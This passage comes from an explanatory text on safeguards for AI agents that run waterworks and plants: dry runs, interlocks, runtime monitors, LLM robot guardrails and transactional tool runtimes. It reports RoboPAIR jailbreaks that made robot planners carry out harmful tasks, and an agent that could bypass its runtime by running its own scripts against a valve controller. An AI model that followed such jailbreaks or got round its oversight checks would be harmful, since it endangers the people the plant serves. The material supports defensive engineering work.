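Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulation and the world, from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same controller does in each. The heater experiment shows a performance gap. The same type of PID controller had an average error of 0.21 in simulation and 0.76 on the real heaters. Part of that gap may come from changing laboratory conditions, which made the real runs hard to repeat.

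A simulation does not have to be exact if the plan can tolerate its errors. The waterworks could test the plan with the pump at 80, 90 and 100 per cent of its rated flow, each under normal and high demand, and accept it only if it works in all six cases. This covers uncertainty about known quantities but not a fault that nobody has modelled. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their twin can validate actions only against faults that engineers have already described. In the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2023), a workshop speaker said that a twin's answers deserve confidence only within a limited domain, and that confidence may vary even there.

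Retrying can make the problem worse. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller developed in simulation may do well by exploiting the simulation's errors. Something similar can happen by chance when an agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. Let g be the share of its proposals that are good, and f the share of bad plans that the simulation wrongly passes. If the simulation passes every good plan, then:

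share of accepted plans that are bad = (1 − g)f / (g + (1 − g)f)

Suppose f, the share of bad plans that pass the dry run, is 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the proposed plans are good, only about 1 per cent of the accepted plans are bad. If only 5 per cent are good, because the problem is hard, nearly half of the accepted plans are bad. A plan that passes after many rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at the first attempt, and a limit on retries is useful even when there is plenty of time.

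### When a pass expires

Even a perfect simulation describes the plant at the time of its last measurements. Suppose the waterworks plan works only while the real level of a tank is within 10 cm of the simulated level. Customers are using more water than the simulation assumed, so the two levels drift apart by 2 cm a minute. A successful dry run is then valid for only 10 / 2 = 5 minutes after those measurements.

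A possible measurement error shortens this:

expiry time = (tolerance − measurement error) / drift rate

If the level sensor may be wrong by 2 cm, the pass expires after 4 minutes. Only unexpected drift counts, because the simulation already accounts for any fall in level it predicted.

The time limit on a dry run's result starts when the level is measured, not when the simulation ends, and the level must stay within its tolerance until the plan no longer depends on it. If the level will stay within tolerance for 240 seconds after the measurement, the simulation takes 40 seconds, and the valve needs 90 seconds to close, including the hold, the agent must issue the command within 110 seconds of the simulation passing. A plan that depends on several readings expires as soon as any one of them leaves its range.

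Some changes are sudden, such as an operator closing a valve. If these happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one has happened within time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

*Darpan* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) measured this effect in a computing network where a program used a digital twin to choose which computer should run a job. The researchers made the chosen computer fail an average of five times a second. When the program compared 32 options instead of one, its decision time rose from 20 to 618 milliseconds, and the share of decisions that became invalid before it could submit them rose from 10 to 97 per cent. The formula predicts 10 and 95 per cent.

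Waterworks change much more slowly. If an unexpected change that matters to the plan occurs once every two hours on average, a dry-run pass that is 5 minutes old has about a 4 per cent chance of being out of date. Even so, a more thorough dry run takes longer, so the state it started from is older by the time it finishes.

### Rechecking at release

The waterworks can reduce this risk by checking again just before releasing the command. The recheck compares the latest readings with the ranges in which the pass is valid, without having to repeat the simulation. If a reading is outside its range, the software cancels the command and the agent does a new dry run. In Wang and Buyya's experiments, a recheck rejected an invalid decision about 2 milliseconds after the program had captured the current state. Without the recheck, the program first sent the job's data to a computer that was no longer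 available, which took more than 3 seconds for the largest files. Within a few milliseconds of a rejection, the program could also submit a backup prepared in advance.

The recheck should come at the end of the 30-second hold. With one relevant change every two hours, the chance of a change between the recheck and the valve closing fully is about 0.8 per cent if the recheck comes after the hold and 1.2 per cent if it comes before.

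Two commands can also pass the same recheck and then conflict. If the agent and another program both find the pump free, each may send it a different command. Wang and colleagues therefore require the software to check that its information is current and to reserve the resource before sending the command.

A recheck can only detect changes that appear in the readings. In Wang and Buyya's tests, it caught every invalid decision, but every failure was already on record when the recheck ran. A valve that has seized since it last moved may look normal until somebody tries to close it. A recheck also does not correct the simulation. If the simulation overestimates the pump's flow, fresh readings of the tank level will not reveal the mistake.

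The valve still travels for 60 seconds after the last recheck. While it moves, the controller can compare the pressure with the simulation's prediction every second and stop the valve if the two diverge. On a spacecraft that stores commands for later, this comparison has to run on board. The comparison depends on the simulation predicting the pressure correctly, whereas independent protective equipment can act on a fixed pressure limit without a prediction.

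## Interlocks and safe states that do not depend on the agent

Voting, holding, compensating and rehearsing all rely on software that works alongside the agent. That software may not protect anyone if a programmer leaves a second route to the doser open, or if the agent's server crashes halfway through a job. Safety engineers therefore argue that separate equipment with its own sensors should prevent injury by stopping the machine, whatever the agent has ordered.

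One argument for independent interlocks is that engineers can test them thoroughly. A device that stops the doser when chlorine exceeds 3 milligrams per litre has one input and one rule, and a technician can check it by feeding it a sample above that limit. Nobody can test a language model on every situation it will meet, and its developer may replace it within months.

Separate equipment can also catch the agent's mistakes. If the agent misreads a unit and orders ten times the correct dose, its plan, dry run and compensation may all contain the same error. The analyser in the pipe measures the water directly, so it can still detect the overdose.

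### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock can be as simple as a switch that cuts the power to a robot when somebody opens the gate of its enclosure. In chemical plants, engineers build the most important interlocks into a safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary controls. Each function of the safety system has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a valve, that acts on the process.

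A chlorine analyser, a small safety controller and a spring-loaded valve in the dosing line could protect the waterworks against overdosing. Electricity holds the valve open, so a power cut or a broken wire closes it. With the valve closed, the doser is in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing the harm that the valve guards against.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) placed language-model agents above a system of this kind in a simulated acetone plant. The agents could start standby pumps and change permitted settings, but they could not alter or bypass the plant's 11 interlocks. When the reactor reaches 4.00 bar, one interlock stops the heating and opens the vents. At 4.35 bar, another also restricts the feed and shuts down the plant.

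These interlocks latch, so they stay active until the reading is back well inside its limit and somebody requests a reset. Without latching, an agent could turn the heating back on as soon as the pressure fell below its limit.

An interlock overrides the agent, but it still needs working equipment. In the simulation, a fault can keep a vent from opening fully when the interlock signals it to. The waterworks' overdose protection should likewise have its own valve, since a stop command to the doser would be useless if the doser's relay had jammed.

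### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time from a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The protection has to finish acting within it:

detection time + logic time + time for the equipment to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

This resembles the earlier inequality for the abort window, but the clock starts at the fault and no time is allowed for a person to decide. Many engineers aim to use no more than half the available time.

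In the earlier overdose example, the analyser detects the problem after 4 minutes. The spring-loaded valve then closes within seconds, but 4 minutes of overdosed water is already flowing to customers. The protection must also stop that water, for instance by closing a valve further along the pipe. If this takes another minute, the protection finishes about 5 minutes after the fault, well within the 20 minutes available.

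Machines that can strike people allow much less time. A light curtain, a row of light beams in front of a machine, stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning these devices, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. A machine that takes half a second to stop therefore needs its curtain at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for a hand reaching through. In the earlier heater experiment, a language model took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action, so a curtain that relied on that model would have to be about 54 metres away.

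An agent can still help with slower faults if it responds before the protection acts. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a pump failed and an interlock would have shut the plant down 6.9 minutes later. GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds per decision with no checks on its proposals. Mistral 7B took almost 7 minutes per decision with a digital twin checking its proposals, which would probably have been too late on a running plant. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, so their results do not include this delay.

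### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts is off immediately | A small dosing pump, which stops almost at once |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | A large water pump, which slows gradually to avoid a pressure surge |
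| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm that must keep holding a container |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but a machine without power may coast, drop its load or send a surge through the pipes. Category 1 avoids some of these hazards if the controls still work. Category 2 allows a quick restart, which is useful when an agent needs to pause a job, but it does not adequately protect a technician reaching into the machine unless separate equipment monitors the standstill. Some machines have no safe way to stop immediately.

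The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets similar requirements. It gives stop controls priority over start controls. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its moving parts or, if it needs to keep power, monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Under the regulation, the emergency stop is a back-up to other safeguards and does not replace them.

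Two provisions directly concern AI. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, let a remote supervisor stop it or move it to a safe position. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning. A manufacturer that uses conventional equipment for the safety functions would probably avoid the second requirement, even if an agent operates the machine.

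### Official advice on AI

In the December 2025 guidance cited earlier, CISA, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and their partners largely support the safety engineers. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies do not rule out all machine learning near the equipment, and their examples include small predictive models in modern controllers that help maintain a known safe state.

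The agencies hold people responsible for safety and recommend a human in the loop. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. Such triggers are more useful than a general instruction to supervise, because reviewers in the studies of approval holds often missed mistakes.

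As a failsafe, the agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set performance thresholds for switching back, include the AI's possible failures in their safety procedures, and keep staff practised in manual operation. At the waterworks, somebody on each shift would need to know how to start the standby pump without the agent.

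Later official advice has mostly concerned AI agents in general and is less specific for a plant operator than the 2025 document. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

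### Taking over before it is too late

An interlock that shuts down the pump may leave the district without water. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, can avoid a shutdown by switching to another controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex as pairing a high-performance controller that normally runs the system with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is at risk. A monitor determines when to switch.

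The monitor must switch while the baseline controller can still recover the situation. Suppose the agent controls the flow into a tank that overflows at 5 metres. At full flow, the level rises 1 centimetre per second, and the baseline controller needs 60 seconds to close the inlet valve. The monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and its sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres. Assuming full flow throughout, to be cautious:

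switching level = overflow level − rise during closing − rise between checks − sensor error

This gives 5.00 − 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 4.25 metres. At 4.8 metres the tank has not overflowed, but the baseline controller may no longer be able to prevent an overflow.

The monitor does not need information about how the agent chooses its commands. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable. In principle, the waterworks could replace the agent's language model without repeating the safety analysis.

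*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this separation holds only under certain conditions, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. The waterworks could easily lose the separation if the monitor used a tank level supplied by the agent, because the tank's safety would again depend on the agent.

Simplex is harder to apply to an agent with varied tasks. The tank has a single numerical limit, but a household robot has no equivalent threshold for when tidying a kitchen is about to become dangerous. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on large models typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such safety methods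 to controllers based on language models.

Even a sound monitor may protect the machine while letting the task fail. According to the driving framework, most of these safeguards focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, not on whether the mission remains feasible. The tank monitor, for example, prevents an overflow but does not ensure that the tank holds enough water for the evening.

### Safeguards for robots that use language models

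*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) shows why a simpler safeguard, a filter that reads only the agent's commands, cannot reliably block dangerous ones. Setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute may be safe when its light curtain is clear and unsafe when somebody is blocking the beam. The filter cannot tell these cases apart, so any fixed answer it gives is wrong in one of them.

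Taukoor and colleagues tested four small language models on 15 pairs of cases. Each pair combined one command with two machine states, one safe and one unsafe. Without the state, no model judged more than one pair correctly in the main test, even with the safety rules in its prompt. When given both the rules and the state, the models judged 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs correctly. A conventional program that applied the rules got all 15 right, as expected, since the same rules defined the correct answers. The researchers recommend checking commands against the current machine state and keeping the controller's independent interlocks.

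RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, supplies that missing information from the robot's map:

1. An engineer writes general rules in advance, such as not harming anyone.
2. A language model that never sees the user's prompt reads these rules and the robot's current map. It turns them into specific constraints, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing.
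3. A conventional program compares the robot's plan with the constraints, and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

The researchers tried to make a robot planner based on GPT-4o carry out seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person. They used ten wordings of each task in three simulated environments. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts to get around a model's refusals.

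| Type of attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Prompt template | 82.3 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2 per cent |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attacks succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, although that test used only 35 harmful prompts.

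These are strong results for a robot under deliberate attack, but RoboGuard is not an interlock in the safety engineer's sense. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but a language model writes those constraints, and it sometimes missed one, for example by failing to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

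RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, a user ordered the robot to collide with a person who was not yet on the map. RoboGuard let the robot explore until the robot found the person, then blocked the collision. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to apply. A bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact would still work, because it does not use the map.

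*GARV* (2026) checks every route that a plan allows, because a command such as "go to the kitchen" may permit a route through a forbidden area. It returns either a certificate or a route that breaks the rules. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that hand-written rules cope badly with cluttered homes and uses a model that interprets images. *EMBGuard* (2026), trained on about 15,100 pairs of images and actions, flags hazardous actions and names the hazard. *RoboSafe* (2025) writes its safety checks as executable code and reports 36.8 per cent less risky behaviour than leading alternatives.

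A plan can also become unsafe after it passes its check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several safeguards in a simulation of a mobile robot arm. A check modelled on RoboGuard stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began, but detected no violations that arose during execution. The researchers built their version to check plans only beforehand, whereas the original RoboGuard kept checking them as the map changed.

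Their own system added a runtime monitor. It detected 61.3 per cent of violations overall, but only 24.8 per cent of those in which a person came too close, mainly because it checked for people only in spaces designated as shared. The simulation randomly determined whether the monitor detected each violation, using probabilities the researchers had set, so these figures are weak evidence of how real sensors would perform.

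Qin and colleagues leave the fastest reactions to the machine's controller or to hardware interlocks. If their supervising software fails, everything halts. They acknowledge that this can cause failures in urgent work. At the waterworks, such a halt could come after the main has closed but before the pump has started.

### Permitted commands that make things worse

An interlock covers only hazards that an engineer has thought of. If the agent closes valve 17 instead of valve 12, pressure and chlorine may both stay within their limits. The utility could add a rule that reopens valve 17 when pressure drops at the hospital it supplies, but somebody would have to foresee that mistake and every similar one elsewhere in the network.

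Vyas and Mercangöz saw an agent make a permitted mistake of this kind in their simulated plant. A drum that collects condensed liquid began to leak 10 minutes into the run. With no agent, an interlock shut the plant down at about 46 minutes. An agent using GPT-5 nano lowered the target level for the drum, which drew more liquid out of it, and the shutdown came at about 23 minutes. The interlocks worked as designed, but because the agent was allowed to change that setting, they could only limit the consequences of its bad decision.

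In further tests, two models repeatedly proposed returning more liquid to the column while the drum was draining, even though they had the relevant readings. Small or older models may be more prone to this than today's best models, but using a better model would not change what an interlock can detect.

Protective shutdowns are also expensive. When no agent intervened, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a shutdown. At an assumed 20,000 dollars each, these shutdowns accounted for about 90 per cent of the financial loss. When the agents made decisions only after important new events, three of the four language models reduced shutdowns to between five and eight. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, still had as many as 15. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so small differences mean little.

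A shutdown is sometimes the right result. In four loss-of-cooling scenarios, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. Shutting down a water supply, however, can itself be hazardous if it leaves a hospital or a fire crew without water.

### One layer among several

Safety engineers readily accept these objections because they design an interlock as one of several layers of protection. The agent's checks are meant to prevent most dangerous situations, and the interlock is meant to handle the rest.

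A calculation with invented figures shows why it is worth having both the interlock and the dry runs and holds. Suppose the agent orders ten dangerous chlorine doses a year, its dry runs and holds stop nine of them, and the overdose interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The interlock is then needed once a year, so an overdose gets through about once a century. An overdose would get through about once every ten years with the interlock alone, and about once a year with only the dry runs and holds.

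Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the dry run and the interlock use the same chlorine analyser, and it reads low, the dry run may approve an overdose that the interlock then fails to stop. The waterworks should give the interlock its own analyser, and technicians should not calibrate both instruments with the same bottle of test solution.

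## Agent runtimes that treat each effect by its reversibility

An interlock can stop an overdose but cannot repair a plan that has failed halfway, so the waterworks still needs the other designs. Each suits a different kind of action. It makes sense to hold a chlorine command until the plan is certain, but the agent can start a pump at once and stop it later. Several research groups have therefore combined the designs in a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The runtime buffers effects it can keep private, compensates for those it can reverse, and holds irreversible ones until the whole task is ready to commit.

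A runtime combines these treatments because no single one suits every action. If the runtime holds every action, the agent never sees the results it needs for planning. A saga lets the agent see those results, but if a later step fails, a step with no compensation may already have run. Sorting actions by reversibility limits the delay to those that need it. As in a saga, a conventional program can handle the recovery.

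### How Atomix settles a transaction

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort the effects of tool calls into three main classes.

| Class | Examples | When the call runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the change |
| Reversible | Changing a database, making a refundable booking | At once | Atomix runs the compensating action |
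| Irreversible | Sending an email, transferring money, moving a machine | At commit | The call never leaves the queue |

For each tool, a programmer writes a short adapter, about 17 lines long, that states the class of the effect, the resources it touches and any compensating action. A transaction then goes through these steps:

1. Record: as the agent calls tools, Atomix notes every resource that the transaction reads or may change.
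2. Seal: once every call has returned or ended, the orchestrator, a program that manages the agent's workflow, closes the list. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
3. Wait for earlier work: Atomix waits until all earlier transactions on the same resources have finished.
4. Recheck: if another transaction has since changed something that this one read, Atomix aborts it and the agent tries again. The utility can add its own check here.
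5. Commit or abort: Atomix releases the held calls, or discards them and compensates for the reversible ones in reverse order.

The third step uses numbers. Each transaction has a number, e, that gives its place in the order. Each resource r has a marker, F(r), which the orchestrator raises to e only when every transaction on r with a number below e has finished. A sealed transaction may commit when:

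F(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it reads or changes

Suppose transaction 7 is flushing a hydrant and transaction 8 will close the main valve on the same pipe. Transaction 8 must wait for transaction 7, even if its own list is complete first, but a transaction in another district doesn't wait for either. In a test where four agents worked on the same customer order, locking each call separately led to about five conflicting updates per run, while Atomix allowed none.

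Atomix releases held calls one at a time, in the order the agent made them. If one keeps failing, Atomix stops and records a partial commit. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no runtime above the tools can prevent partial commits, because preventing them would require a commit protocol in the devices. The agent should therefore call the pump before the valve. If the pump fails to start and its tool reports the failure correctly, the valve stays open.

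### While a call waits in the queue

When Atomix holds a call, it immediately sends the agent an acknowledgement that the call is queued. In Mohammadi and colleagues' main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings run at once and return real confirmations, and only the email is held. Nothing else in the plan depends on it, so the agent can finish its work without knowing whether the email was sent.

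Commands to machines often come in the middle of a plan. Suppose the waterworks classes every physical action as irreversible, as Mohammadi and colleagues' list suggests. The agent orders the standby pump to start and receives an acknowledgement. It needs to see a steady flow before deciding whether to close the main. But the pump will not start until the transaction commits, and the orchestrator cannot seal the transaction while the agent is still deciding. If the agent mistakes the acknowledgement for success, it may order the main closed before the pump has started.

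One solution is to commit the pump's start as a separate transaction. The agent then gets a real flow reading, but a later failure will require compensation. Another solution is to classify the start as reversible, which is reasonable while the pump only returns water to its source.

Predicting the result is less useful for held commands. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a runtime in which the model predicts a slow tool's output, plans its next step from the prediction, and keeps that step only if the real output matches. A held pump command produces no output until after it is committed, so the prediction can't be checked before the valve command has also been sent. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) instead holds each unsafe call until the calls it depends on have finished, and cancels it if one of them is cancelled. This resembles the earlier rule that the valve closes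 only if the pump reports a steady flow.

A runtime can also refuse a call instead of queuing it. *MemTX* (2026) blocks an irreversible call while relevant information, such as a customer's eligibility for a refund, is still provisional, and tells the agent why. The agent can then settle the question and retry. For a valve command, a refusal is probably safer than an acknowledgement, because the agent is less likely to mistake it for a completed action.

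### Tests with injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They gave each tool call a 30 per cent chance of a fault. In some faults, the call took effect but the agent received an error. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unrepaired changes.

With Atomix, the agent succeeded cleanly in 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent). With six of the alternatives, including a saga, it did so in between 0 and 7 per cent. With checkpoint replay, which saves the state of the workflow and repeats the work from there after a failure, it succeeded in 16 tasks (53 per cent), a statistical tie with Atomix. A larger comparison with fewer faults also ended in a tie, so the evidence does not show that Atomix recovers better than checkpoint replay.

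The two methods differ more clearly on irreversible actions. In 500 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that ended with a message to a real mail or web endpoint, and made it abort for reasons such as a tool failure, an outdated reading or a timeout, so no message should have gone out. In another 500, the message was valid, and every method sent it each time.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
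|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two older methods, with a gate written for the email tool | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Checkpoint replay failed because restoring the agent's earlier state does not recall a message already sent, which is known as the output commit problem. The zero failure counts are good evidence for holding irreversible calls, although 500 trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. They don't show that only Atomix can achieve this. Its advantage is that it needs less code than the two older methods, which take 30 to 50 lines for each tool.

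Atomix does not check whether an action makes sense. It committed all 22 transactions whose content the researchers had made invalid, but none of them when a check was added. So on its own it would not catch the mix-up between valves 12 and 17 either.

### Cordon and Agentic Transaction

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, build a check of the content into the commit condition. In simplified form:

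commit only if valid(T) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, which is valid if it fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. E is the set of external effects, such as messages, which must all still be unsent. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to roll back. Cordon makes the local changes in a shadow copy that the agent can read as if it were real, and holds the external effects in an outbox.

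Cordon judges validity by recording which earlier results each action used. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log and stop it from being sent. A waterworks could use such a record to trace a valve command to the pressure reading behind it, and refuse the command if the reading came from a sensor under repair.

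Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a violation. An ordinary agent committed all 45 violations. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time and detected 5 more afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that build up over several steps, the kind Cordon checks for, so the perfect score probably overstates how well it would work in general.

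The shadow copy is hard to reproduce in a waterworks because a pipe, unlike a file, cannot have a private second version. The nearest equivalent is a simulation, which may be wrong. Nearly all the agent's useful actions would therefore sit in the outbox. After a crash, the outbox never resends a dispatched effect without evidence that the first attempt failed, which is a sensible rule and would suit a doser.

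Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, designed their runtime for data analysis. The agent explores the data, runs some code and validates the result. Only validated changes become visible to later steps, and after a failure the runtime retries, rolls back or compensates. Validation combines execution errors, a language model's review and a measure of the model's confidence in its own text:

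confidence = exp(average log probability of the words or word fragments)

The runtime calculates this confidence for important parts of the code with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence barely changes the confidence, the code is probably not based on it, and the agent tries again. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6 per cent improvement over leading agents on data benchmarks, which measure the quality of the analysis rather than the prevention of harm. At the waterworks, a choice of valve based on an out-of-date map could easily pass this check, because the choice would depend heavily on the map.

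### Engineering files under stricter checks

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that change engineering designs, such as a cooling plate for a battery, and commit each new version to an official record. The weaker of its two sets of checks covers version numbers, isolation of drafts and changes to the record just before a commit. The fuller set adds engineering checks, such as whether the intended change happened and whether a test result belongs to the current design.

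A language model attempted 72 episodes under each set. A third of the tasks were routine, a third had ambiguous requirements, and in the rest, conditions changed during the work.

| | Fuller checks | Weaker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions attempted | 64 | 28 |
| Blocked | 64 | 12 |
| Hazardous commits | 0 | 16 |
| Episodes completed | 54 | 52 |
| Episodes handed to a person | 18 | 4 |

The stricter checks did not reduce the number of completed episodes. All 18 unfinished episodes under the stricter checks went to a person after six turns, whereas most of those under the weaker checks involved a hazardous commit. Agents made more unsafe attempts under the stricter checks, perhaps only because they tried again after a block.

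The 64 out of 64 result is less impressive because the same rules defined an unsafe action and blocked it. The experiment also used simulated tools acting on design files and test results, so no machine moved.

Another of Wang and colleagues' tests bears more directly on a plant with unreliable sensors. Their runtime holds a change if it lacks any of four required observations. If each is missing with probability p, independently of the others, the share of valid changes held should be:

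1 − (1 − p)⁴

At p = 0.2 this gives 59 per cent, and the researchers measured 55.5 per cent. All the held changes went through once the observations returned. When they made the software treat missing observations as satisfactory, it let through 48 of 200 hazardous changes. Holding is the better choice for a design file, but during a leak the waterworks would need a fallback for each missing reading.

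### Wrong labels and missed calls

All these runtimes depend on correct information about each tool. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors into Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials of each:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
| No compensating action | 35 irreversible effects escaped |
| Too few resources listed | 66 conflicts between transactions |
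| Too many resources listed | No errors, but more waiting |

When in doubt, engineers should therefore list too many resources rather than too few. Atomix also missed 12 of 28 conflicts when it compared resource names as plain text, because two names can refer to the same thing. At the waterworks, for example, one program might call a valve "valve 12" while another calls it "the Mill Street valve".

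Other recovery systems make similar assumptions. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the ACRFence runtime needs someone to identify which effects are irreversible, and the Planarian runtime needs compensating actions to exist and succeed.

Those effects are hard to identify. *Can You Undo It?* compares a draft registry's ratings of software tools, on a five-level reversibility scale, with ratings based on hints from the tools' developers. The two differed on 118 of 481 tools, and in 33 of those cases the hints implied that an action was easier to undo than the registry indicated. A human reviewer matched the registry on only 75 of 148 tools and chose a less reversible class for 67. The reviewer was a co-author who mostly approved an AI's suggestions, so neither the registry nor the reviewer's ratings are a reliable standard. Still, the disagreement suggests that a utility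 should not accept a supplier's label without testing it.

An adapter can also misreport a result. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had agents design metal brackets with real engineering software. The agents committed 18 brackets whose records marked the mounting holes as no longer meeting the requirements. The adapter ignored that entry and always reported a match. A separate audit script passed 17 of the 18 because it misread the hole positions. One hole was centred 120.5 millimetres along a plate about 120 millimetres long. After the researchers corrected the adapter, a replay rejected all 18.

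These checks don't apply to calls that bypass the runtime. Chen and colleagues limit Cordon's guarantees to operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. If the waterworks agent can run its own scripts, it could write one that contacts the valve's controller directly. The utility can prevent this by making the controllers accept commands only from the runtime and the operators' consoles. A technician can still turn the valve by hand, so the runtime also needs the valve's measured position.

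### One valve command, two classes

An action's class can change after an engineer has labelled it, as with the dosing step in the saga. *Revisable by Design* treats the share of a task's actions that are reversible as a property of the task's tools, known before the task begins. *SPECMEM* (2026) gives each tool a fixed mark for whether the software may run it early, but acknowledges that some calls need individual decisions. A payment, for instance, may be safe to run early only if it carries a number that prevents duplicates. Atomix's published algorithm can distinguish such calls because the adapter chooses the class from the call's details, but those details don't include the pressure in a pipe.

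Consider the command to close the main valve, again with invented figures. After the valve shuts, and before the standby pump starts, the pressure in the district falls by 0.5 bar a minute. The groundwater around the pipe is at 0.3 bar. If the pressure inside falls below that, dirty water can seep in through the leak, and reopening the valve would carry it towards customers. The closure is therefore reversible only if:

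time to reopen < (pressure − groundwater pressure) / rate of fall

Reopening takes 90 seconds, including the 30-second hold. If the pressure is 4 bar when the valve shuts, it takes (4 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 7.4 minutes to fall to the groundwater's level, so an operator has nearly 6 minutes to order the valve reopened. If heavy demand has already lowered the pressure to 1 bar, the fall takes only 84 seconds, and even an order sent at the moment the valve shuts may be too late. The same tool and command therefore produce a reversible closure at 4 bar and an irreversible one at 1 bar.

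Even in the first case, the compensation comes too late if the rest of the transaction takes 10 minutes to settle. The runtime should therefore settle each transaction before the earliest deadline among its compensations.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how reversible an action is in robot tasks. In one task, a robot has to fill a box and then tape it shut, and a single setting changes the tape from easily peeled to permanent. Taping too early is the same mistake with either tape, but the robot has less chance of correcting it when the tape is permanent.

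*POLAR* comes closest to a solution for agents. Before each call that changes something, it searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call. Some of these actions count only if a condition holds in the current state. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. At the waterworks, the pressure inequality could serve as such a condition.

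In simulated customer service, POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, mostly for weaker models, and often lowered it for stronger ones. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they are only weak evidence of how useful POLAR would be for controlling a valve, but they suggest that refusing every doubtful call reduces task completion.

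*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), from a company that develops such a runtime, uses a simpler rule. A call counts as reversible only if it goes through the runtime's own buffer, which can restore the earlier state without outside help. No valve command meets that test, so by default a person would have to approve every one. Metere warns that people who face this many requests start approving them without reading, which agrees with the studies of reviewers discussed earlier. Metere proposes verifying an agent's procedures in advance and asking a person only about the rest. A waterworks, for example, could approve in advance a procedure for closing the main above a certain pressure, and have the agent ask an operator when the pressure is lower.

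### From emails to valves

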